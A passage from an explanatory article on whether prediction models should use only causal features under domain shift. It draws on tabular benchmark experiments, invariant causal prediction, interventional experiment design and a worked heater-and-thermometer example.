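Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 1,000 training examples from a known causal graph, then shifted the label, the features or the confounders by amounts from 0 to 10. Using all features gave the best accuracy on the shifted data, except when a strong shift affected only the effects of the label. In that case, using only the causal features was more accurate.

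### Sixteen tasks with real domains

For their main experiment, Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks with tabular data, such as survey answers and hospital records. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark for studying shifts between domains. For each task, they trained models on some domains, then measured accuracy on held-out data from the same domains (in-domain) and on data from other domains (out-of-domain).

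They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A broader set of "arguably causal" features added those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect the label. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal. They affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis can also change how people eat, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

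Half of the tasks illustrate how the domains differed and how few features passed the strict test:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | White respondents | Other racial groups |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese |
| High income | 23 | 15 | 4 | Other US regions | New England |
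| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | Other education levels | No high school diploma |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | Outside the South | The South |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Other insurance | Medicare |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool | 15 | 13 | 9 | About 700 schools | 10 other schools |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | US citizens | Non-citizens |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and tried 50 settings of each. They chose among the settings by in-domain accuracy, without using any data from the new domain. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

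Models that used all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well in every task as those that used only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer every time.

The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, out-of-domain accuracy runs from about 82.5 to 83.5 per cent for diabetes and from about 95 to 96 per cent for unemployment, so the choice of features could have changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The range is about two points for death in hospital. For income, accuracy runs from about 60 to 80 per cent, so the gap could be much larger. Accuracy can hide differences when one answer is much more common than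 the other, but the conclusions held when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, which gives each answer equal weight.

Causal features started from lower accuracy and didn't have the advantage of losing less of it between domains. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone. Causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model ignored its inputs and always predicted the more common outcome, so its stability is no reason to prefer it.

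Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the label. Used alone, these features predicted no better in-domain than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, but they don't claim to have refuted the theorem. The easiest assumption to doubt is that every direct cause is present, since education, past smoking, sex and marital status cannot be all the causes of diabetes.

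When causes are missing from the data, other features can stand in for them. The thermometer in the heater example improves the prediction because it carries information about N, which represents everything else that affects the room, such as sunshine or an open window. Blood pressure similarly gives a diabetes model indirect evidence about causes that the survey never recorded. The missing causes weaken the experiment as a test of the theorem, but its results are still useful as practical guidance, since most real data sets are missing causes too.

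The classification also depends on judgement, and Nastl and Hardt expect that they made some mistakes. To check whether any single mistake could matter, they removed causal features one at a time and added features to the arguably causal set one at a time. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of features. Apart from some cases in the online learning task, no reduced set clearly beat the full set. These checks can't rule out that several mistakes together hid a better causal set. Algorithms for inferring causes from data didn't find a better causal set either. One, the PC algorithm, identified causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and for unemployment it picked the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is surely a result of being unemployed.

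The exception in the online learning task fits neither side's position well. Predictions for new schools improved when the model's inputs left out which skill a question tested, such as rounding, although the skill is plainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A plausible explanation is that the training data contained too few examples of some skills, which would violate the coverage assumption of Vuong and colleagues, but Nastl and Hardt leave the question open.

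In some tasks, the shifts were probably too mild for causal features to show an advantage. Nastl and Hardt measured how much the relation between features and label changed between domains, using a distance with no natural unit. It was 0.01 for lead in children's blood and over 13 million for unemployment, and in both tasks models using all features predicted better than models using only causal ones. The distances depend on the data set, so they can be compared only roughly across tasks, but the result does not seem to be limited to data in which nothing changed.

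A larger change between domains doesn't give causal features an advantage if it also changes how the label depends on its causes. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. If a cause has different effects in two places, a model trained in one can fail in the other, even if its features include every cause.

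If the domains differ only by covariate shift, it makes sense to use every feature, because a model that gets close to the best predictions in one domain will also do well in the next. Nastl and Hardt suggest a somewhat more general version of this reasoning to explain their results. This reasoning fails when the link between a spurious feature and the label changes.

Some non-causal features helped prediction in a new domain because their link to the label still held there. For example, removing the hospital's identity significantly reduced out-of-domain accuracy in predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals serve populations with different risks, and the new domain consisted of patients who had spent more than 47 hours in intensive care, presumably in the same hospitals. The X-ray network that identified the hospital from a metal token used much the same information.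 If the new domain had consisted of new hospitals, that information would have been useless or harmful to prediction.

Effects of the label can also be stable across domains. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The training and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears but may leave the other unchanged. A model that uses the causes and the unchanged symptom is still invariant and can be more accurate than one that uses the causes alone. In general, if there is no hidden confounding, the most predictive invariant set contains every feature except the shifted effects of the label and anything downstream of them.

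In the heater example, suppose that every home also has a second thermometer of one standard model, with noise variance 1 everywhere. Averaging its reading with X1 gives an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of X1 alone. Someone who dropped the second thermometer because it isn't a cause would lose accuracy and gain no robustness to changes in the first one. The advice to use only causes is therefore too strict, even for someone who cares only about invariance. But doing better requires knowing which thermometer changes between environments, and data from one environment can't show that.

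Kostin and colleagues also ask when partial causal knowledge helps if a few labelled examples from the new domain are available. They study linear regression with several candidate models, each trained on a different set of features that might be invariant. The number of new examples needed to pick the better candidate grows as the reciprocal of the difference in their errors. They prove that no algorithm can reliably avoid this growth. The old rule's error exceeds that of X1 alone by 1.60 at s² = 4 but by only 0.064 at s² = 1.6, where telling the two apart would take about 25 times as many examples.

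Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts, which create large differences between the candidates. In favourable cases with d features, choosing between candidates takes a number of examples proportional to d to come within ε of the best possible error, whereas training on the new domain alone takes a number proportional to d/ε. After a small shift, the better candidate is hard to identify, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

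### Benchmarks on which both accuracies rise

On many benchmarks, the models most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on data from a new domain. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and many have taken it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern results instead from how the benchmarks were chosen.

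Three models of the heater example show the problem when each is tested in two new places. The models differ in the weight they give the thermometer.

| Weights (X1, X2) | Error in training, s² = 0.25 | Error in new place, s² = 0.5 | Error in new place, s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

At s² = 0.5, the model that relies most on the thermometer is the best in both places. A benchmark built on this shift would score such models highest, and a researcher who saw only these results might conclude that relying on the thermometer is harmless. At s² = 4, the order of the three models is reversed. A benchmark can expose a shortcut only if the features that help on the training distribution do harm on the new one. Accuracy on the new distribution then no longer rises with accuracy on the training distribution.

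Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. When they checked the leading data sets, most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training domain also tended to have higher accuracy in the new one. This suggests those data sets cannot test what researchers use them to test. Nastl and Hardt's tasks show a similar pattern across sets of features, since the full set was best in both kinds of domain. Their results are good evidence about those particular shifts, but poor evidence about what would happen if a strong spurious correlation were reversed.

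This criticism may be circular. If a benchmark counts as well specified only when shortcuts do harm on it, no benchmark could provide evidence that shortcuts are harmless. The criterion is useful for testing whether a model relies on a shortcut, but it would bias estimates of how often shortcuts cause trouble in real use. A sample of naturally occurring shifts would be better for those estimates.

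Even a natural sample can mislead if researchers report only one overall figure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that accuracy on the line can result from pooling unlike examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new domain for examples on which the usual ordering of the models does not hold. MIT EECS reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for exceptions will always find some by chance, so failures shared by patients with the same diagnosis are more convincing than failures on a scattered set of images.

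Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building benchmarks. A change of hospital software could also serve as one. Nastl and Hardt describe earlier work in which models trained on patient records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital replaced its clinical information system in 2008. The models stayed surprisingly accurate when the researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts defined by experts. The new software had changed how the records described patients, rather than the patients themselves. Nastl and Hardt say that this result may support causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships, but the experiment did not establish that they do.

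### Predicting and choosing an action

A model can predict well and still lead to bad decisions, even if the population stays the same. In a well-known case that Nastl and Hardt retell, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals in 23 American states to build a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma looked safer than they were. Hospitals sent them to intensive care as a matter of policy, and the aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

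A low predicted risk is correct for asthmatics who receive the usual care, but sending them home would remove the treatment that keeps their risk low. The doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), while the records give P(death | asthma) under the existing policy. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because they would receive the same intensive care.

The heater has the same problem. In the environment with good thermometers, the best predictor gives the dial a weight of 0.2. Someone who read this as the dial's effect would turn it up by 5 units to warm the room by 1 degree, and the room would warm by 5 degrees. The weight is small because it describes how much the dial adds to the prediction once we know the thermometer reading, but turning the dial also changes the reading. This mistake can occur even if the environment stays the same, and better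 predictive accuracy won't correct it.

Many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on any sign of rain, causal or not, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Causal knowledge becomes necessary when the action can influence the predicted outcome.

Even then, restricting the model to causal features isn't always enough. In the version of the heater example with people at home, the dial is a cause of the temperature, and its best predictive coefficient is 1.5 when v = 1. But turning the dial up by one unit warms the room by only 1 degree, because it doesn't change who is home.

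## What do interventions reveal that observation cannot?

Observational data can show which variables depend on one another, but often not which one affects the other. An intervention can settle the direction, because changing a variable changes its effects but not its causes. How much an experiment reveals depends on which variable it changes, and some interventions show that a shortcut is unreliable without identifying any causes.

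### Three graphs, one data set

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the heater example, the arrows run X1 → Y → X2, from the dial to the temperature to the thermometer. If all the readings come from one place, where s² = 0.25, two other graphs fit them equally well. In X1 ← Y → X2, the temperature drives both the dial and the thermometer. In X1 ← Y ← X2, the thermometer drives the temperature, which drives the dial.

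In the first of these alternatives, Y has variance 2, X1 = Y/2 + noise with variance 0.5, and X2 = Y + M as before. These equations produce the same variances and covariances as the true ones. Those values fully determine the joint distribution of Gaussian variables with mean 0, so a longer table wouldn't help distinguish the two sets of equations.

*Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) builds on a theorem of Verma and Pearl. Observation cannot distinguish two graphs if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same "v-structures", places where two unlinked variables both point at a third. None of the three graphs above has a v-structure. The graph X1 → Y ← X2 has one, and the table rules it out because the dial and the thermometer would be uncorrelated under that graph.

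With extra assumptions, researchers can sometimes infer the direction of causation without an experiment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) lists several assumptions that earlier researchers have used, including non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear effects and equal noise variances.

Time order can also help identify causes from observational data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to forecast simulated time series, then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. They prove that with an ideal forecaster, a past value directly affects a variable exactly when the forecast distribution for that variable is sensitive to that value. In their simulations, the method matched or outperformed older ones. The proof assumes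 that no effect happens within a single time step and that hidden variables create no false links. If a thermometer takes a minute to respond, readings taken every second would satisfy the first condition, but hourly readings would not.

Without such help, someone has to intervene. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention hard if it entirely removes the target's dependence on its causes, and soft if some of that dependence remains. Setting a variable to a fixed value and randomising it are both hard interventions.

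A single hard intervention on Y separates the three graphs. If somebody forces the room to 3 degrees above normal, the thermometer moves under the true graph but the dial doesn't. Under X1 ← Y → X2 both would move, and under X1 ← Y ← X2 only the dial would. An intervention on the dial can be less informative. Under the true graph it moves the temperature, which rules out the other two graphs. Under either of those, nothing else moves, so the experimenter couldn't tell them apart. In general, an intervention reveals the direction of a link if it acts on exactly one of the two linked variables. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove that, under reasonable conditions on the experiments, interventions divide the groups of indistinguishable graphs into smaller ones.

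Soft interventions work less directly. Suppose people start opening windows at random, which raises the variance of N from 1 to 3. This changes the equation for Y but not the dial's distribution or the thermometer's response to the temperature. If the graph were X1 ← Y → X2, two mechanisms would have to have changed. One is the distribution of Y, and the other is the dependence of X1 on Y, because the slope for predicting X1 from Y falls from 1/2 to 1/4. This rules out the graph only if the experimenter knows that just one mechanism changed.

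The direction of the arrows matters for prediction too. All three graphs give the same best prediction of Y while nobody interferes, namely 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2. They disagree once somebody sets one of the inputs:

| Graph | Best prediction of Y after somebody sets X1 | Best prediction of Y after somebody sets X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X2 | 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 | X1 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | 0.89·X2 | X1 |
| X1 ← Y ← X2 | 0.89·X2 | 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 |

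No two rows are the same, so if a predictor is told which input somebody has set and gives the best prediction in both situations, an observer could work out the right graph from its predictions. The predictor must therefore contain that information, even if nobody trained it to draw graphs. Good predictions in only one of the two situations might not be enough to identify the graph, because a predictor that correctly ignores a hand-set thermometer fits both of the first two rows.

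### How many experiments?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph over N variables. An experiment that randomises only one variable of a pair shows whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are linked but, in the worst case, not the direction of the link, and one that randomises both shows nothing about the pair.

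One experiment per pair of variables is not always enough. If an experimenter randomises a thermometer's reading and the temperature doesn't respond, the temperature may affect the reading or the two may have no link. To find out which, the experimenter must either randomise the temperature in a separate experiment or observe both variables without intervening.

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments suffice for N variables when N is greater than two, and no order of experiments does better in the worst case. Randomising many variables at once, each independently of the others, reduces the number to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down.

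The saving comes from using binary numbers to choose the targets. Each variable gets a different number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Eight variables need the numbers 000 to 111 and therefore three experiments. But all three randomise variable 111, so the experimenter can't distinguish an arrow into it from no link without a fourth round that has no intervention. With seven variables, 111 can stay unused, and three experiments are enough.

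Laboratories may be able to manipulate several variables at once but not half of them. If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number as

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂(k)

which equals N − 1 when k = 1.

| Variables | One at a time | Up to 8 at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | 9 | 6 |
| 64 | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 319 | 11 |

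These are worst cases, in which every variable has a link to every other. Observational data often determine part of the graph before any experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that the number of further experiments needed depends only on the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair has a link of unknown direction. If that group has ω members, log₂(ω) experiments, rounded up, are enough and may all be necessary. In the heater example, the links of unknown direction are dial–temperature and temperature–thermometer. The largest such group has two members, so one experiment is enough, and the intervention on Y works.

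The counts rest on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias, and that the experimenter knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment. For cases with hidden common causes, they only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2·log₂(N) experiments on several variables at once, are enough. In practice, experimenters must estimate the dependences from finite samples, and that can matter more than the choice of which variables to intervene on.

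Hauser and Bühlmann tested this on 4,000 randomly generated models with 10 to 40 variables. When all dependences were known exactly, their two methods for choosing interventions found the graph in clearly fewer experiments than random choice did. The advantage was still visible with 5,000 measurements per intervention. With 500, the methods no longer did significantly better than picking at random among the variables that still had an unresolved link, and with 50, completely random targets did equally well. A laboratory with small samples would therefore gain little from choosing its targets carefully.

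The method that needed the fewest experiments intervened on slightly more variables in total than a method that chose randomly among the unresolved variables. It is therefore the better option when each experiment is expensive, but not when the expense comes from each variable manipulated.

### Finding the causes of one variable

Someone who wants to predict Y needs its causes rather than the whole graph. Peters and colleagues developed a method for this, invariant causal prediction, which uses data from several environments and doesn't require knowing what changed between them. It has three steps:

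1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of Y on those inputs has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment.
3. Keep only the inputs that appear in all the subsets that pass.

The set of Y's direct causes should pass the test, as long as nobody has intervened on Y itself and no hidden variable confounds the relation. If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5 per cent of the time, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent. When it passes, the third step can keep only true causes, because that step discards any variable missing from even one passing subset. The probability of naming even one false cause is therefore at most 5 per cent, however many subsets the method tests.

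The guarantee doesn't promise that the method will find anything. In the heater example there are four subsets to test. Take a first environment with s² = 0.25 and X1 of variance 1, and compare it with an environment where only the thermometers differ (s² = 4), with one where only the dial differs (X1 has variance 4), or with both:

| Inputs used to predict Y | Only the thermometer noise changes | Only the variance of X1 changes | All three environments |
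|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| X1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| X2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| X1 and X2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| **In every subset that passes** | **Nothing** | **X1** | **X1** |

Changing the thermometers leaves the distribution of the temperature unchanged, so "no inputs at all" passes. Because this empty set shares no member with {X1}, the method names no cause. The data show that any rule using the thermometer is unstable, but they can't show that the dial affects the temperature, even with ten more environments that use other thermometers. Peters and colleagues note that, in general, intervening on the effects of Y only rules those variables out as causes.

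Changing the dial's variance has the opposite result. The temperature now varies more, so the empty subset fails and the method identifies X1. But {X1, X2} also passes, because the best weights on dial and thermometer remain 0.2 and 0.8 however much the dial varies. Someone with only these two environments would correctly identify the cause but could still deploy a rule that fails when the thermometers change. Both kinds of change are needed to identify the cause and expose the shortcut.

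With small samples, the method returns no features rather than wrong ones. When only the dial's variance changes, the slope for predicting Y from X2 alone moves from 0.89 to 0.95. With 100 examples per environment, that difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so the test would often miss it. Both {X1} and {X2} would then pass, and because they share no features, the method would again return nothing.

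Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, a separate intervention on each input is enough to identify all the direct causes of Y. Two environments can also be enough if the noise in every input changes between them by independent random amounts. In some graphs a single intervention is enough, provided it acts on the "youngest" cause, the one that all the other direct causes affect. The strength of the intervention also matters. In one of their examples, the effects of two causes partly cancel, and setting each cause to its own average value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the experiments reveal nothing.

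The environments don't have to come from experiments. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 American high-school pupils to study what affects whether a pupil later completes a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 recorded attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Two effects had confidence intervals that excluded zero: a higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Nobody can check this answer against an experiment. The split must also use something that the outcome doesn't affect. Splitting the heater data into high and low thermometer readings would select for unusual temperatures, and even the true cause could then fail the test.

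If an environment changes Y's own mechanism, as the open windows do, {X1} fails too. Often every other subset also fails and the method returns nothing, which is uninformative but avoids naming a false cause. If a wrong subset passes, Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the method should still name only direct or indirect causes of Y, not its effects.

Searching through subsets of inputs becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and an image has far more than twenty pixels. This is one reason later work penalized violations of invariance during training instead.

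### Gene deletions in yeast

Biology is one of the few fields where such claims can be checked, because geneticists can delete one gene and measure what happens to the others. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and the deletion strains as another. They predicted whether gene A affects gene B without using the strain that lacked A, then checked the prediction against that strain. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting A pushed B's activity into the lowest or highest 1 per cent of its normal range.

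Eight of the method's predictions could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2 per cent of the time. No competing method had more than two correct predictions among its strongest eight. Access to interventions did not guarantee success, since one of these competitors had used both the normal and the deletion data to search for a graph.

The method made only eight predictions out of millions of possible pairs, and the result depended on the settings. When Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted less well, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. Two of the original eight were wrong, even though the threshold should have kept the probability of even one false prediction near 1 per cent. Some assumption probably failed, and they suggest hidden variables, nonlinear effects or deletions that also disturbed other genes as possible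 reasons. A true effect may also have failed their test of correctness by chance.

In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, the method's guarantee held. Across 100 kinds of model, it selected a false cause at most about 5 per cent of the time, while every competing method had error rates of 40 per cent or more in some of them. However, it was less likely to find all the causes. A method that exploits non-Gaussian noise had the highest rate of recovering the exact set in 54 of the 100 settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

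### When the variables are hidden in pixels

All of this assumes a table with one column per variable. A camera pointed at the heater and the thermometer records thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents the dial setting. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables and the graph that connects them from such raw data.

The variables themselves are now ambiguous. Suppose a network compresses each image into two numbers from which it can redraw the image. The numbers might be the true variables, X1 and X2, but X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 would work just as well. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that observation alone leaves this kind of ambiguity even if the pixels are a polynomial function of the true variables, so each number the network finds may be a weighted sum of all of them.

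*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proves that hard interventions, which fix a variable at a set value, can separate variables that a learned representation might otherwise mix. Suppose we collect images in which somebody has fixed a heater's dial (X1) at 3 while the thermometer reading (X2) varies. A mixture a·X1 + b·X2 varies across these images unless b = 0. If we require one of the network's outputs to stay constant on them, that output can depend only on the dial.

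The result recovers only the variables on which somebody has intervened. The others, which may include a shortcut, can remain mixed together. The order and scale of the recovered variables are unknown. If the interventions are soft, Ahuja and colleagues can separate the variables only into small groups whose members stay entangled. But they need no assumptions about how the variables are distributed or which affect which.

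There may also be no record of which variable each experiment changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) deals with this case and doesn't require the pixels to be a polynomial function of the variables. It proves that, for two hidden variables, undisturbed data plus one hard intervention on each can be enough to recover both variables and the causal direction between them. It also proves that the variables' order and scale can't be recovered without more direct supervision.

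Some methods assume that the learner knows which interventions share a target, but not what the target is. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) points out that, for interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing the targets. The names of the learned variables are arbitrary, so a learner who can group the experiments by target can call the targets "variable 1", "variable 2" and so on.

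For a bird classifier, this would require a set of images in which an intervention fixed the background while the bird varied, another in which an intervention fixed the bird while the background varied, and a record of which set each image belongs to. Ordinary photograph collections have neither such sets nor such a record. Even with this data, the network would separate the two variables without identifying which one represents the bird, so the designer would still have to decide which is the core feature.

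### Networks trained on simulated experiments

A computer can generate random causal graphs, simulate experiments on each, and train a network to infer the graph from the data without a hand-built statistical test. Chen and colleagues describe two obstacles. Existing networks usually handle only one form of experiment, but interventions can be hard or soft, act on one or several variables, and have known or unknown targets. A network trained on simulated data may also do badly on real data that differ from the simulations.

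They deal with the first obstacle by pooling all the experiments in one table and adding a column for each experiment. If the network finds an arrow from the column "experiment 2" to the dial, then experiment 2 must have acted on the dial. They deal with the second obstacle by replacing the general simulator. Given a new data set, their program searches for graphs that fit it reasonably well, simulates fresh data from each, trains on these examples, and then predicts the graph. It predicts only the arrow directions that the experiments can determine.

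Chen and colleagues report that this method beat earlier ones on standard benchmark graphs, both at finding arrows and at detecting which variables the experiments had changed. The simulated examples can't add information the original experiments lacked, so if three graphs fit the data equally well, all three will turn up among the training examples.

Other networks predict the result of an intervention directly, without inferring a causal graph. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) simulated 100,000 systems of 3 to 10 variables that change over time, each with and without an intervention. The interventions held a variable at a fixed value, added a constant shift to it, or made it follow a changing pattern such as a wave. A small network received the series without the intervention, along with a description of the intervention, and had to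 predict a variable's value when the intervention began or shortly after.

On 1,000 new systems, the network's squared error was 99 per cent of the error from always predicting the average. The network predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a linear regression fitted separately to each series, with no training on interventions.

Thumm and Chen see signs of causal understanding in the network's low predictions for variables that the intervention could not affect, which averaged 46 per cent of the true values, against 95 per cent for targeted variables. But these low predictions are errors, because an unaffected variable keeps its ordinary value, which was well above zero on average. A better sign is that the predictions for targeted variables rose by a third when Thumm and Chen gave the network the wrong targets. The network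 was evidently using the information about targets, although its predictions for unaffected variables also rose, by 13 per cent.

They also tested whether training on varied interventions helps. A network trained on all three kinds got the direction right more often than one trained only on fixed values (70.4 against 63.9 per cent), and its predicted effects correlated better with the true ones (0.82 against 0.69). However, its average absolute error was larger (81.7 against 69.7). It was also trained on 100,000 systems, compared with 10,000 for the other network, so the gains may come from the extra data rather than the variety.

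## Does mixing data from many environments remove the shortcut?

Mixing data from many environments usually weakens a shortcut, but removes it only if the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label in the mixture as a whole. In most large training sets, the photographs, texts or robot recordings already come from many places, often without environment labels. The number of places matters less than whether the link between the spurious feature and the label differs among them.

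### Pooling and randomising the thermometer

Suppose we pool equal amounts of data from homes with good thermometers (s² = 0.25) and homes with poor ones (s² = 4), without labelling which type of home each data point came from, and fit a linear rule. A linear fit depends only on variances and covariances, and pooling averages these, so we get the best rule for a single home with the average noise variance, 2.125. This rule gives the thermometer a weight of 1/(1 + 2.125) = 0.32, compared with 0.80 when all the thermometers are good. The average noise variance would have to reach 19 to lower the weight to 0.05, and adding more homes with good thermometers would raise the weight again.

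An experimenter can also break the link on purpose by starting with the good thermometers and, in some of the examples, replacing X2 with an independent random value of the same variance, 2.25. If q is the share of examples left unchanged, the covariance of X2 with X1 falls from 1 to q, its covariance with Y falls from 2 to 2q, and the weight on X2 becomes q/(2.25 − q²).

| Training data | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error at s² = 0.25 | Error at s² = 4 | X1 alone does better when s² is above |
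|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good thermometers only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| Equal mix of good and poor | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 5.25 |
| X2 random in 2% of examples | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 1.6 |
| X2 random in half | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 6.75 |
| X2 random in nine tenths | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 43 |

Randomising half the readings protects against poor thermometers slightly better than pooling does, even though the training data contain no poor thermometers. It also reduces accuracy where the thermometers are good. The weight on the reading reaches zero only when every reading is random.

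These rules are linear, but a neural network can learn a nonlinear one. The best prediction is always X1 plus a fraction of the gap X2 − X1. That fraction is 0.8 with a good thermometer and 0.2 with a poor one. The size of the gap helps indicate which kind of home the data came from, because the gap's variance is 1.25 with good thermometers and 5 with poor ones. So in the equal mix, the best flexible predictor uses a fraction of 0.56 when the gap is 1, 0.27 when it is 3 and 0.20 when it is 5.

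So a flexible predictor learns when to rely on the thermometer instead of learning to ignore it. This predictor is more accurate than the linear rule on the pooled data, but it handles only failures that resemble those in training. If every thermometer in a new home reads one degree too high, the gaps stay fairly small and the predictor keeps relying on the thermometers.

### Shorts, sun and ice cream

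A 2022 argument holds that diverse data cannot solve the problem when an important variable is missing from the inputs. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts, and it cannot see the weather. Among people in shorts, 90 per cent buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25 per cent when it isn't. The rate the model needs is

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 · P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 · P(no sun | shorts)

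The argument's original formula used P(sun), the share of all days that are sunny, where this one has P(sun | shorts). That is a mistake, because people choose shorts partly for the weather, so sun is more likely on days when they wear them. P(sun) would be the right weight if somebody made everyone wear shorts regardless of the weather, because wearing shorts would then be unrelated to the sun. The original formula therefore gives P(ice cream | do(shorts)), provided that the sun is the only common cause of wearing shorts and eating ice cream.

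Mixing data from different environments does not by itself remove the shortcut. Suppose people in two towns wear shorts on 80 per cent of sunny days and 20 per cent of other days. In the first town, half of all days are sunny, so P(sun | shorts) is 0.80, and 77 per cent of people in shorts buy ice cream. In the second, only a tenth of days are sunny, and 45 per cent of people in shorts buy ice cream. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 66 per cent for people in shorts, which is wrong in both towns, and more examples from the same towns would not change that. The model could learn a separate rate for each town if the data were labelled by town, but the pooled data have no such labels.

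The corrected formula also accounts for a type of failure that the original does not. If an employer in the first town makes shorts part of its uniform, P(sun | shorts) falls to 0.50 for its staff and their ice cream rate falls to 57.5 per cent, although the climate is the same.

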